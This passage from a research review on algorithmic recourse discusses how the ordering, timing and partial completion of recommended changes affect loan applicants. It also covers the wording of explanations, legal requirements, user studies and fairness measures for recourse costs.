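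On the Adult dataset, ROSE and FASTAR both found advice for everyone, but the invalidation rate was 0.04 for ROSE and 0.51 for FASTAR. ROSE's advice required more than twice as much change as FASTAR's, which leaves a larger margin for error. On the COMPAS dataset, the rates were 0.01 for ROSE and 0.05 for FASTAR.

These tests provide little evidence about order, because ROSE changed an average of 1.02 attributes on Adult and exactly one on COMPAS. On German Credit it changed about two, but the researchers did not test the same changes in reverse order. ROSE's advantage could come entirely from which attributes it changed and by how much. The only evidence that order matters is the formula and an illustration with two attributes.

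A safety margin can backfire when errors build up. PROBE, a method designed to withstand a single error, recommended large changes on the German Credit dataset. Its recommendations failed 24% of the time with one normally distributed error, but 70% of the time with accumulated errors. The researchers attribute this to longer plans giving errors more chance to build up.

ROSE had another advantage in these tests because the simulated errors followed the same formula used in its training. Real errors may be different. For example, an applicant who loses their job could fall short on every remaining step at once.

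### Stopping partway and applying again

*Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhou, 2023) studies people who complete part of a recommendation, reapply, and get new advice if the model rejects them again. One applicant might have enough money to pay off only two of four credit cards. Another might reapply after a monthly raise of $800, hoping that it will be enough even though the advice was $1,000. A third might mistake a list of changes for a list of alternatives and make only one.

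In Zhou's model, a person covers a fixed share *u* of the distance to the target in each round. With *u* = 0.5, someone told to save $1,000 more saves $500. For attributes with separate categories, such as housing type, the person makes the recommended change with probability *u*.

#### When the total effort cannot rise

Stopping early saves effort if the target is well beyond what the model requires. If the target is a $1,000 raise but $800 is enough, an applicant who takes the risk of stopping at $800 avoids the effort of getting the other $200. This is more likely when the lender adds a margin to the target to protect people from errors.

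Zhou proved that reapplying never increases the total effort if the method always recommends the closest acceptable profile. Suppose the closest profile is 10 units of effort away and another is 12 away. After the applicant moves 4 units towards the first, it is 6 away and the second is at least 8 away, so the advice stays the same. The proof also covers methods that pick the closest profile from a fixed list, such as approved people in the training data.

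Zhou's model moves all numerical attributes forward together, whereas many people finish one change before starting the next. The same reasoning applies to these people as long as effort adds up across attributes and no change affects another. But if an applicant pays for a course out of savings and then stops, they are closer to the target in one respect and further away in another. A different target may now be the closest, and the total effort can rise.

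#### When the advice keeps changing

Many methods do not reliably find the closest target. Some improve a profile in small steps until no nearby change helps, so different starting points can lead to different targets. In Zhou's example, the model approves two profiles: $10,000 in savings with $1,000 of debt, and $40,000 in savings with $4,000 of debt. An applicant has $20,000 in savings and $2,000 of debt, and the method recommends the $40,000 profile. The applicant gets halfway, to $30,000 and $3,000, and reapplies. The method now recommends the $10,000 profile, and going halfway there returns the applicant to $20,000 and $2,000, so the cycle could repeat forever.

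Methods that search at random can also send people back and forth. In a simulation with five targets spaced evenly around the starting point, people who went halfway each time made about ten times as much total change as those who completed the first recommendation. With *u* = 0.1, they made more than 40,000 times as much. This arrangement is an extreme case because every target lies in a different direction.

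The effects were smaller on real data. Zhou used the DiCE software to test 24 combinations of dataset, search method and way of choosing a target on Adult and German Credit. Most people with *u* of at least 0.3 succeeded within 30 rounds. On Adult, total effort rose by up to 80% for some methods when people chose among 20 targets partly or wholly at random and went 30% or 50% of the way in each round. But on German Credit, with the same search methods, people who did less in each round needed less total effort. Zhou suggested that this was because the German data have more attributes that change all at once, so a person was more likely to make at least one such change early and win approval.

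In practice, nobody is likely to apply for a loan 30 times. Zhou noted that applications may cost money and that a credit check can slightly lower the applicant's score, but the tests did not include these effects.

Zhou proposed letting applicants disclose earlier applications so that lenders can give consistent advice, but doubted that storing earlier targets would help much with complex models. But if the earlier target were replaced only when a new one now takes less effort to reach, the effort already spent plus the effort remaining would never exceed the original amount. This holds under the assumptions of the proof, provided the lender's model stays the same.

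### Advice that expires

Even someone who follows a recommendation exactly may finish too late. Suppose an applicant needs $5,000 more in savings, and rising living costs reduce their balance by $100 a month. Depositing $5,000 today would be enough, but if the deposit takes a year to arrange, they will need $6,200.

De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, studied the effect of delay using causal models in which each attribute depends on present and past values of its causes. They kept the lender's model fixed, so advice could fail only because people's circumstances had changed. If circumstances vary randomly without a trend, advice based on similar people remains optimal however long the applicant waits. If there is a trend, such as inflation, the best advice can depend on when the applicant acts.

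Advice for a particular individual relies on inferring that person's unobserved factors, but the factors that will matter next year do not exist yet. De Toni and colleagues proved that such advice cannot be optimal unless the future is fully predictable. Their model draws new unobserved factors at every point in time, whereas Plečko and colleagues let part of a person's circumstances carry over, which makes the future easier to predict.

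Delay matters because the applicant usually cannot fix every attribute at its target with a hard intervention. Advice usually covers only some attributes, and most actions are additive. Asking for new advice at the later date does not solve the problem, because the new changes would also take time.

#### Why a safety margin may not be enough

The lender can add a margin by asking for more than the model requires today. In the savings example, an extra $1,000 would protect the applicant for ten months. De Toni and colleagues proved that any fixed margin will be too small for some combination of trend and delay. A moderate margin may still be enough if the trend is slow and the applicant acts soon. But without a forecast, the lender cannot tell whether a margin is too small or requires unnecessary effort.

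Their alternative is to plan for the date when the changes will take effect:

1. A forecasting model generates many profiles that the applicant might have on that date.
2. The algorithm applies a candidate set of changes to each profile and finds the case furthest from approval.
3. It adjusts the changes to improve that case, with a penalty for asking too much.
4. It repeats the process, gradually reducing the penalty, until the changes work in every forecast or it can make no further progress.

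The lender has to run the algorithm separately for each possible date.

#### How well forecasting worked

In one set of tests, De Toni and colleagues used causal models of three datasets (Adult, COMPAS and a simulated loan dataset) and added trends and seasonal swings. They trained a forecasting model on the first 50 time steps and measured the share of recommendations that were valid at later steps. They also ran three methods without forecasts, each with a small and a large safety margin. The table compares the best of these six results with the forecasting method's result.

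| Dataset | Step 50 | Step 60 | Step 70 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, best without forecast | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Adult, with forecast | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| COMPAS, best without forecast | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| COMPAS, with forecast | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Loan, best without forecast | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Loan, with forecast | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.72 |

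Forecasting helped most on the loan data, where the other methods deteriorated quickly. On Adult, a margin worked just as well. On COMPAS, the forecasting method fell behind by step 100 because its model had underestimated the trend. With a perfect forecast, it outperformed all the others.

The loan result at step 100 averaged 0.72 over the ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.41, which is close to the largest possible for that average. The method probably worked for almost everyone in most runs and for almost no one in the rest, so a lender could not rely on the average.

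The forecasts also changed which attributes were in the recourse set. In the loan data, applicants could change income and savings, but only income had a trend. The forecasting method recommended changing income, and the others did not. In the Adult data, the forecasting method recommended changing only working hours, which had a trend. A similar method without forecasts recommended changing both education and hours, which was probably more than people needed to do.

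These results come from simulated trends. De Toni and colleagues could not test the method on real histories because banks rarely share records of the same people applying more than once.

#### One date for every change

The algorithm places all the changes at a single future date. It treats a three-year degree, for example, as one change that takes effect on completion. If it recommends getting a degree and building up savings, both changes take effect after three years, even if the savings needed only six months. The method can account for a delay, but it cannot determine which change the applicant should make first or what happens between them. De Toni and colleagues suggest that research on dynamic treatment regimes, which plan a series of decisions over time, could help to address this limitation.

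### The cost of waiting

A recommendation that will still be valid in four years may be of little use to someone who needs a loan this year. Beretta and Cinquini (2023), in *The Importance of Time in Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore added waiting time to the recourse cost:

total cost = effort of the changes + λ × waiting time

A larger λ gives more weight to waiting time. Without this term, causal methods may favour changes near the start of a causal chain, since these have many knock-on effects. For example, such a method might recommend university to someone who wants a higher salary, even when a short training course would bring results much sooner.

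Beretta and Cinquini assign a response time to each arrow in the causal graph. One version of the cost uses the time of the slowest route from any changed attribute to the outcome. The other averages the routes' times, giving more weight to routes with larger effects. Suppose a course raises income by 6 through better skills after three years, and by 2 through new contacts after one year. The slowest route takes 3 years, and the weighted average is (6 × 3 + 2 × 1)/8 = 2.5 years. If a third route adds only 0.1 to income after ten years, the slowest-route measure rises to 10 years, but the weighted average rises only to about 2.6 years.

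The original average fails when routes have opposite effects. For example, with effects of +6 and −6, the weights add up to zero and the average is undefined. Beretta later corrected this by ignoring the signs.

Beretta and Cinquini tested whether ordinary causal recourse favours slow changes, using 10,000 simulated records based on the German Credit dataset. The same effort improved the outcome by 0.181 when put into education and by 0.137 when put into income. Education would therefore take roughly a quarter less effort to achieve a given improvement, so a method that ignored time would recommend it. They did not calculate how the advice would change if the method penalised waiting. The result also depends on equations they wrote themselves. In the equations from an earlier study, education had no measurable effect and income had the largest.

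If a person has a deadline, the method can treat waiting time as a limit instead of something to minimize. It would then look for the plan that takes the least effort among those that work in time. Beretta points out that a shorter deadline leaves fewer attributes that the person can usefully change.

#### Which change to start first

The slowest-route measure assumes that a person starts every change at the same time. Often they can't, and the order of the changes then affects how long they wait. Suppose an applicant can do only one task at a time. A course takes 3 months and raises their income a year after it ends. Saving enough money takes 6 months and counts immediately. Both changes will have taken effect after 15 months if the applicant takes the course first, but after 21 months if they save first.

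If the applicant takes the course first, they finish it in month 3, reach their savings target in month 9 and meet both requirements in month 15, when the higher income arrives. If they save first, they finish the course in month 9 and the higher income does not arrive until month 21. Both orders take the same effort and lead to the same final profile, but saving first takes six months longer. In a case like this, the faster order starts with the change whose effects take longest to appear after the work is done. The waiting cost is the same for both orders, so it does not measure this difference.

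### Advice for several rounds of decisions

A lender could also tell applicants how long a recommendation will stay valid. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that aims to keep recommendations valid for *T* rounds of decisions when places are limited and the required score can change from one round to the next.

Their simulated applicants behave less predictably than those in most studies. They may fail to make a change, especially a large or difficult one, and they may wait up to *T* rounds before reapplying. They are more likely to give up after repeated refusals or when the advice asks for large changes.

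A recommendation with more changes has more ways to go wrong. If three changes each succeed 80% of the time, independently of one another, about 51% of people will complete all three.

The method has two parts, both of which learn from repeated simulations. One chooses a target score high enough to remain acceptable. The other finds changes that lead to that score, and learns to prefer attributes that people find easier to change. Ceccon and colleagues measured two outcomes:

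- reliability, the share of people accepted among those who made all the recommended changes and reapplied
- feasibility, the share of refused people who made all the changes and reapplied

When people were advised to reach only the most recent passing score, reliability was about 0.4, so most of those who made all the recommended changes still failed. The new method could reach a reliability of about 0.95, but fewer people managed to complete the changes. Feasibility fell further as *T* increased from one round to five, because people had to change more for the advice to remain valid longer. Adding a fixed margin to the passing score also improved reliability, but at the same reliability, fewer people could follow the advice than with the learned target.

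Ceccon and colleagues say their advice is guaranteed to be valid, but their evidence is a high success rate in simulations that treat attributes as independent. They acknowledge that they cannot prove their training method will find a good solution, and that real applicants could get poor advice while the system was still learning.

In *Algorithmic recourse in sequential decision-making for long-term fairness*, Gumucio and Zhang (2026) consider people who face a decision repeatedly and receive help along the way, such as a job training programme. Their framework, SCARF, chooses how much to change in each round, given the changes recommended earlier and their effects on other attributes. The lender's decisions also affect the person's next profile. A single budget covers everyone in all rounds. Because each round has its own changes, SCARF can represent a plan in which someone improves a skill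 before increasing their income.

Gumucio and Zhang proved that if more effort never does harm and has diminishing returns, spreading effort over several rounds is never worse than leaving it all until the last. For example, if the benefit of a step equals the square root of the effort put into it, 4 units of effort in one round bring a benefit of 2, while 1 unit in each of four rounds brings a total benefit of 4.

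Many changes in a typical recommendation do not have diminishing returns from the start. Completing a quarter of a course does not earn a certificate, and a quarter of a deposit does not secure a house. The proof also compares spreading the effort only with leaving everything until the end. It does not establish which of several changes to make first, or whether making them all in the first round would be better.

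## What affected people are told and what they can use

A refused applicant sees a letter or a web page, not the causal model or the search used to produce the recommendation. The wording determines how much planning the applicant still has to do.

### Four ways to advise the same applicant

A hypothetical applicant needs three changes to get a loan: a vocational certificate, $6,000 more income and $1,500 less credit card debt. The better-paid jobs within their reach all require the certificate. The lender could write to them in four ways.

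| Form of advice | Wording | What the applicant decides | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for refusal | Low income, no vocational qualification, high card balance | What to change, by how much and in what order | The amounts, and whether one change would be enough |
| Unordered recourse set | Earn $6,000 more, get a certificate and pay off $1,500 | How to make each change, and the order | That the jobs require the certificate |
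| Fixed sequence | Get the certificate, then a job paying $6,000 more, then pay off $1,500 | Whether to follow the plan | That the card payment can come at any point |
| Partial order | Get the certificate before the new job, and pay off the card whenever it suits you | When to pay off the card | Why the certificate comes first |

A fixed sequence saves the applicant planning, but it can cost them money. If they already have $1,500 to spare and the card charges 20% interest, waiting a year to pay it off costs about $300. The partial order avoids this because it restricts only the two steps that depend on each other.

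Telling an applicant to get a certificate before a job doesn't explain why the order matters. Employers may require the certificate, or the method may only have calculated that it makes the job easier to get. In the second case, an applicant whose cousin would hire them without the certificate could reasonably start with the job. Adding a reason, such as "because employers require it", would let the applicant know which case applies.

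All four letters also leave out the attributes that the applicant should not change.

### Why attributes are not actions

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argued that advice to change an attribute often doesn't match any action a person can take. To increase their income, for example, a person has to do something like look for another job, ask for a raise or work more hours, and each of these may affect other attributes differently.

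Their main example, which resembles the one from Pawelczyk and colleagues, contrasts a raise with a move to a new employer. To put invented numbers on it, suppose a lender approves anyone for whom

income in thousands of dollars + 2 × years in the present job ≥ 60

A lender gives applicants one point for each $1,000 they earn and two points for each year in their job. An applicant who earns $48,000 and has been in the job for 4 years has 56 points. The lender advises them to earn $4,000 more, which would bring their total to 60, enough for the loan. If they move to a job that pays $53,000, they exceed the recommended raise, but their time in the job drops to zero and their total falls to 53. If they stay for another year and get a raise of $2,000, half the recommended amount, their total reaches 60 and they get the loan.

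A causal graph with one arrow from income to length of employment could not represent both changing jobs and waiting for a raise. The same rise in income comes with less time in the job if the person changes jobs and more if they wait. The method would need a separate action for each, as in the action lists of Ramakrishnan and colleagues and of Naumann and Ntoutsi.

The problem gets worse when the lender doesn't disclose that it counts time in the job, because the applicant may then change it without knowing that it matters, as Ustun and colleagues also warned. An ordered list of changes has this weakness too, unless it names the attributes to leave unchanged. But a model may use many attributes, and a letter covering them all would overwhelm most people.

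Barocas and colleagues also questioned how methods compare changes in different attributes. Depending on the lender's data, a year in the job might be treated as equivalent to $5,000 of income or to $10,000, but neither figure measures the applicant's effort. If a raise takes six months of gruelling work and six more months in the job would be enough for approval, the applicant might as well wait. An applicant who needs the money now and has a better job offer would take the new job instead.

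A person who has made only some of the recommended changes can be worse off than when they started. In one example, more debt counts against applicants with low incomes but in favour of those with higher incomes. If a recommendation combined more income with more debt, an applicant who borrowed first and had to reapply before their income rose would have a weaker application. Raising their income first would avoid this risk.

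#### How much a lender should know

Advice that fits a person's life requires information about their health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox because a lender has to intrude on people's privacy and make assumptions about what is good for them in order to help them make their own choices. The lender also gains power over them. For example, it could recommend changes that lead to a loan at the interest rate that earns it the most, without mentioning other changes that would lead to a cheaper loan.

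A sequence of changes gives the lender more of this power than a list of reasons does, because the lender makes more of the decisions. Barocas and colleagues proposed that lenders should at least disclose how they generate explanations, and that lawmakers should consider a duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the duty lawyers owe to clients. They also called for records of the routes that successful applicants took. These records would also help with ordering the changes if they included the date of each step.

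### What the law requires

Neither US credit law nor EU law requires a lender to give a refused applicant a feasible plan.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Lenders list these reasons, in practice up to four, in an adverse action notice. As Barocas and colleagues explain, the official interpretation doesn't require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notice can list "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

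The official interpretation suggests two ways to select the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for people who only just passed or for all applicants, then list the factors on which the applicant falls furthest behind. These factors may be the hardest to change, which is a drawback if the list is meant as advice. But the list can still help explain the refusal, since a person refused mainly for something outside their control may want to know that and contest the decision. A counterfactual explanation that mentions only the easiest changes could hide the main reason.

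In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where such decisions are allowed, people can generally ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that providing a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might meet the duty by explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result.

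This comes close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues had proposed. They saw that some changes may need to happen together, and suggested calculating the effect of a change in income combined with a change of career, so that the result is realistic. But an explanation of how different data would have changed a past decision can leave out how a person could make those changes.

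Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation concerns a decision already taken, and the article contains nothing about future steps, their feasibility or their order. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems.

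Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to go further and treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise. If an applicant made the recommended changes, the lender would have to approve the loan even if it had since changed its model. This would protect people whose plans take a long time, but it would not help someone who cannot get from one step to the next, because the promise covers only the final profile.

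### Asking people what they can do

A lender could ask applicants about their circumstances instead of guessing. *GAM Coach* (2023) presents an interactive tool that first shows a refused applicant five plans. The applicant can then rate each attribute from very easy to impossible to change, set a range of acceptable values, limit the number of changes and ask for new plans. They can also try out values to see how the model's score changes.

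The researchers tested the tool with 41 crowdworkers, who played applicants who had been refused a loan and looked for plans they would accept. They took about nine minutes on average and typically saw about 15 plans. The plans they chose changed 2.11 attributes on average. Twelve people lowered the maximum number of changes from the default of four, seven of them to one and five to two. This suggests that many people would rather avoid long plans than get help putting the changes in order, although someone playing an applicant cannot weigh a short, hard plan against a longer, easier one very realistically.

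Participants disagreed about which changes were easy. Nine of the chosen plans came from people who had marked the loan amount as impossible to change, and six from people who had marked it as very easy. Thirty-three of the 41 participants chose a plan that reflected preferences they had entered, and the other eight chose one of the original plans. The study had no comparison group, so part of this difference may come from participants seeing more plans.

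Thirty-two participants tried out values of their own. Together they explored 99 attributes, only 39 of which the suggested plans would change. People evidently wanted to know about the attributes that a short list leaves out. But Barocas and colleagues warn that a tool for testing values can reveal the lender's model if people run enough tests, which gives lenders a reason not to offer one.

#### Guided questions

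Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse*, compared free exploration with a guided process. Their guided interface shows one plan at a time. The applicant rates the plan, marks how achievable each change would be, and either accepts the plan or asks for another. They modelled the free-exploration interface on *GAM Coach*.

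Twelve people, recruited through a call to university students, used both interfaces while playing fictional loan applicants. No difference in their ratings was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few people. Their comments were mixed. One preferred the guided interface because the other took too long and was confusing, while another found it more exciting to have several plans and more control. Neither interface asked participants whether one change would become easier after another.

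PEAR, a method by De Toni and colleagues, asks people to choose between complete plans. After each answer, it applies the first step of the chosen plan to the person's profile and bases the next question on the result. Someone who chose a plan that begins with a course would next compare plans that start after the course. They would have to imagine being in that position, which the simulated people in PEAR's tests did not have to do.

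#### Scores and rankings

In *Towards User Guided Actionable Recourse*, Yetukuri, Hardy and Liu (2023) ask affected people for their preferences before generating any plan. A loan applicant might want 80% of the effort to come from changing the length of the loan and 20% from changing its amount. Applicants can also set limits on each value and rank changes such as finding a guarantor or a co-applicant. In a survey of 40 people, 60% said they would rather give preferences on individual attributes than receive either one plan or several standard ones.

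If an applicant ranks a guarantor above a co-applicant, the method considers the guarantor first when it looks for a plan. Applicants could easily mistake this ranking for the order in which they should make the changes.

Many people find it hard to put numbers on effort. Rawal and Lakkaraju, in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*, therefore ask only which of two changes is easier, and work out the numbers from the answers. Each attribute *f* gets an ease score *s*<sub>f</sub>, and

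probability that someone finds *f* easier than *g* = *s*<sub>f</sub> ÷ (*s*<sub>f</sub> + *s*<sub>g</sub>)

One method compares two plans with no changes in common by pairing each change in one plan with each change in the other and averaging the probabilities.

Ranking individual changes by ease is not enough to show which plan is likely to be easier. One plan is to borrow less and wait until you are older, and the other is to move house and earn more. With ease scores of 10 for the loan amount, 3 for the address, 2 for income and 1 for age, the first plan has a 55% chance of being the easier one. With scores of 10, 9, 8 and 1, the ranking is the same but the chance falls to 32%. Rawal and Lakkaraju's method recovered scores like these from simulated answers, including some that compared whole plans instead of single changes, but they did not survey real people.

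### Can a cost for each attribute express "easy only after that"?

Suppose a new job takes 10 units of effort without a certificate and 2 with one, and the certificate takes 3. The applicant needs only the job to get the loan. The true efforts are:

- job alone: 10
- certificate, then job: 3 + 2 = 5
- job, then certificate: 10 + 3 = 13

A method that learns one effort score per attribute and adds them up gives both orders the same total, *c*<sub>certificate</sub> + *c*<sub>job</sub>, and gives the job alone *c*<sub>job</sub>. If the certificate takes any effort, the job alone always has the lower total. The method will therefore never recommend the certificate as a way to make the job easier, although that plan takes half the effort.

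Asking more questions doesn't help, because the method has no parameter for recording the answer. If the applicant keeps choosing "certificate and job" over "job", the method can treat those answers as mistakes or give the certificate a negative cost. With a negative cost, it would recommend certificates to people who are not looking for a job. The weighted sum in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* has the same limitation, because it also has one term per attribute.

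Under Rawal and Lakkaraju's rule for comparing plans, adding a change can make a plan look easier, but for the wrong reason. Suppose the ease scores are 1 for getting a job, 3 for paying off a debt and 9 for taking a course, with higher scores meaning easier. The job alone has a 25% chance of being easier than paying off the debt. Adding the course raises that chance to 50%, because the rule averages the job's 25% with the course's 75%. This would happen even if the course had nothing to do with the job.

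The cost of a change has to depend on the person's situation when they make it. PEAR's cost formula allows this. With a link weight of −8, the job has a cost of 10 before the certificate and 2 after it. But the formula subtracts the same 8 from every change in that attribute, so a smaller raise with a cost of 5 before the certificate has an impossible cost of −3 after it. Naumann and Ntoutsi instead multiply the cost by a discount, which keeps it positive. A discount of 0.2 reduces 10 to 2 and 5 to 1.

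If employers will not consider anyone without the certificate, the method has to represent that requirement as a precondition instead of a cost. PEAR's search procedure can check preconditions before each action, but someone has to supply them.

People could supply some of the constraints on order if the questions allowed it. In *GAM Coach*, an applicant who can't get a better-paid job today might mark income as impossible to change, and the tool would then leave income out of every plan. With a third answer, such as "possible, but only after something else", plans could still include a change in income, and the lender could ask what has to come first. For 10 attributes, asking about every ordered pair would take 90 questions, so a practical tool would probably ask only about changes in the plans under consideration.

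### What user studies have tested

A search found no user studies comparing ordered with unordered advice. The closest studies examine whether people want explicit steps, whether they understand targets, and how they plan around a timetable.

In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024), Singh, Miller and colleagues compared three kinds of explanation: the profile of a typical case, a counterfactual explanation, and a directive explanation, which recommends actions that lead to the counterfactual profile. In the study, 165 crowdworkers considered invented cases about loans or about employees who might resign. About half of the crowdworkers had to choose which of two explanations was more "actionable", without being given a definition of the word. This group chose directive explanations most often and typical profiles least often.

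The other participants rated each explanation on seven questions. In both settings, they rated directive explanations higher than counterfactual ones for helping them break an action into explicit steps. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether they could identify at least one feasible action. Apparently, people felt they could think of something to do when they knew only the target, but found it harder to work out the steps. Because the directive explanations added actions as well as steps, the study's results don't establish whether the order of the steps helped.

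These ratings measure what people thought they could do, which can be misleading, as the preliminary results in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) show. Participants who saw Shapley values, which indicate how much each attribute contributed to a decision, felt more able to act on the decision but did about as well in tests as people who had seen no explanation. Counterfactual explanations did improve test performance.

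#### Ranges instead of single targets

An applicant who must reach an exact bank balance has less room for error than one who can aim for a range. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, tested both types of target on 252 people, using a model that decides on loans from the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and its term. Each person saw either ranges or single values, presented as plain numbers, in sentences or in a visual display.

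People who saw ranges answered more questions about the model correctly. They also felt they understood it better and were more confident in their answers. The style of presentation affected how long people took but not how well they understood.

Ranges could also help with side effects. If the lender in the earlier example gave a range for time in the present job, the applicant would know that moving to a new employer might take them outside it. The lender would then also have to give ranges for attributes the applicant isn't supposed to change. A range still describes only the end point, so the applicant would not learn from it that they cannot afford a course.

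#### Planning around a timetable

In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025), participants acted as career counsellors for students who had been refused an internship, and chose up to four courses for them from a three-semester timetable. Each course raised one of four skills by one point. The student had to be accepted as soon as possible because they were at risk of losing their home. Participants earned a larger bonus for faster plans that succeeded.

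On some tasks, every participant saw the reasons for refusal as a ranked list of the three most important skills, and on others a more detailed explanation. The timetable fitted the explanation in some tasks and clashed with it in others. In the tasks where they clashed, seven combinations of courses would lead to acceptance, but the student could complete only one of them within two semesters, and the counterfactual explanation described a different one. The table gives the result for the more detailed explanation first and the ranked reasons second.

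| Detailed explanation | People | Accepted | Semesters when the timetable clashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 100 | 78.5% vs 77.2% | 2.90 vs 2.47 |
| Bars showing each skill's weight | 100 | 81.0% vs 79.2% | 2.62 vs 2.52 |
| Two counterfactuals | 102 | 88.1% vs 72.3% | 2.95 vs 2.36 |

The differences in acceptance in the first two experiments were not significant. The semester figures include only plans that succeeded, which could range from 2 semesters at best to 3 at worst. When the timetable fitted the explanation, one counterfactual did slightly better than ranked reasons (2.00 semesters against 2.08).

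Most people followed the counterfactual explanation closely, even when it meant a delay they knew could be harmful. People given ranked reasons more often skipped an important skill because its course came too late. Yet about three-quarters of participants in each experiment preferred the more detailed explanation, so preference is a poor guide to which form of advice works best.

Upadhyay and colleagues built the clash into the task, so the size of the delay is meaningful only within that task. Their ranked reasons were also more informative than many real notices, because they reflected the model's true weights and covered three of the four attributes. An applicant can do much less with a letter that lists "length of residence".

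The experiments didn't test advice about order. Participants had to fit courses into semesters, but no course was a prerequisite for another, and the model used only the final skills. Researchers could adapt the task by adding prerequisites and giving each group the same courses as an unordered list, a fixed sequence or a partial order. The recommended sequence should work badly for some of the timetables. If people follow a sequence as closely as they followed the counterfactual explanations, a fixed order could do more harm than an unordered list in those cases, and a partial order might avoid some of that harm.

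## Unequal burdens from order and dependence

The same recommendation can take much more work for someone without savings, free evenings or a relative who can lend money than for someone with all three. If such differences correlate with sex, race or age, one group may find a lender's advice harder to act on than another, even when the lender approves both groups at the same rate.

### How researchers measure unfair recourse

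#### Equal average distance

Most research on fairness in automated decisions compares the decisions themselves, such as the share of each group that gets a loan. Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse Across Groups*, instead compared how far refused people are from acceptance. For a refused person with profile *x*, they define

*r*(*x*) = distance from *x* to the nearest profile that the model accepts

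The unfairness between two groups is then

| average *r* among refused people in group 1 − average *r* among refused people in group 2 |

*On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example. The incomes of two groups follow bell curves centred on the lender's cut-off, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first group and 2 in the second. The lender approves half of each group and makes no mistakes, so the decisions pass several common fairness tests. But refused people are on average 0.8 below the cut-off in the first group and 1.6 below it in the second, so those in the second group need raises twice as large on average.

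#### Equal cost of interventions

Distance treats attributes as independent. Von Kügelgen and colleagues replaced it with the effort required for the easiest set of interventions under a causal model, and again compared the two groups' averages.

Two groups can have equal average recourse costs even when individuals are treated unfairly. Suppose a lender decides loans on one yes-or-no attribute, which is "yes" for men who have a hidden factor and for women who lack it. If half of each group has the factor, the lender approves half the men and half the women, and the average costs are equal. Yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision if their sex had been different.

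Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore also compare each person with a counterfactual twin, the profile that the same person would have if they belonged to another group and their unobserved factors stayed the same:

unfairness = largest | *r*(person) − *r*(twin) | over all people and groups

Here *r* is the cost of the easiest interventions. A test on the Adult data used a model trained without sex, age or nationality and covered ten people with unfavourable predictions from each of eight groups. The cost for a person differed from the cost for their twins by 24.3 on average and by 61.5 at most.

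The largest difference involved a woman aged 38 or over from outside the US, who had finished high school and worked 25 hours a week. Her easiest plan was to work 92 hours a week, at a cost of 67. For an otherwise identical American man, the easiest plan was to get a professional degree, at a cost of 5.5.

These costs match a scale on which one more hour of work a week counts as much as one more level of education. Few people would agree that a professional degree takes a twelfth of the effort of working longer hours. A different scale could make the gap much smaller, but the two plans would still be very different. Working 13 hours every day is also hardly feasible.

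The main objection to twins is that they require strong causal assumptions. Kavouras, Tsopelas and colleagues, in *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups*, call the approach impractical for this reason. To construct the woman's twin, the researchers needed equations for how sex and nationality affect education, occupation and working hours, and an estimate of her unobserved factors. Different equations can fit the same data but give different results for the same individual, as in Plečko and colleagues' example of a course and a test score. The group comparison also needs a causal model, but it doesn't require estimating what a person would be like with a different sex or nationality.

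#### Equal success within a budget

Kavouras and colleagues proposed a measure that compares how many people can succeed with a limited amount of effort. For a budget *c*, recourse is fair if

share of group 1 who can win approval at a cost of at most *c* = share of group 2 who can do so

In their example, a company's model turns down ten employees for promotion, five from each of two racial groups. With a budget of 2, 60% of the first group and 80% of the second can get promoted, so the first group is worse off. The average cost of recourse is still higher in the second group, at 2.2 compared with 2.0, because one employee in that group has a cost of 6.

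Another of their measures counts how many actions work for most members of a group, without considering costs. Among white, married, full-time clerical workers in private companies in the Adult data, eight combinations of changes worked for at least 70% of the men, but only two worked for at least 70% of the women. The changes included moving to a managerial job and working overtime.

The result depends heavily on the threshold. Seven of the eight combinations for men worked for exactly 70% of them, while both combinations for women worked for about 75%. With a threshold of 72%, the men would have one option and the women two, so the bias would appear to be against the men. Kavouras and colleagues recommend using several settings and as many of their measures as possible.

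### The same changes in a different order

All of these measures compare starting points with end points. The following example, constructed for this report, shows how two people with the same starting and end points can still face different burdens.

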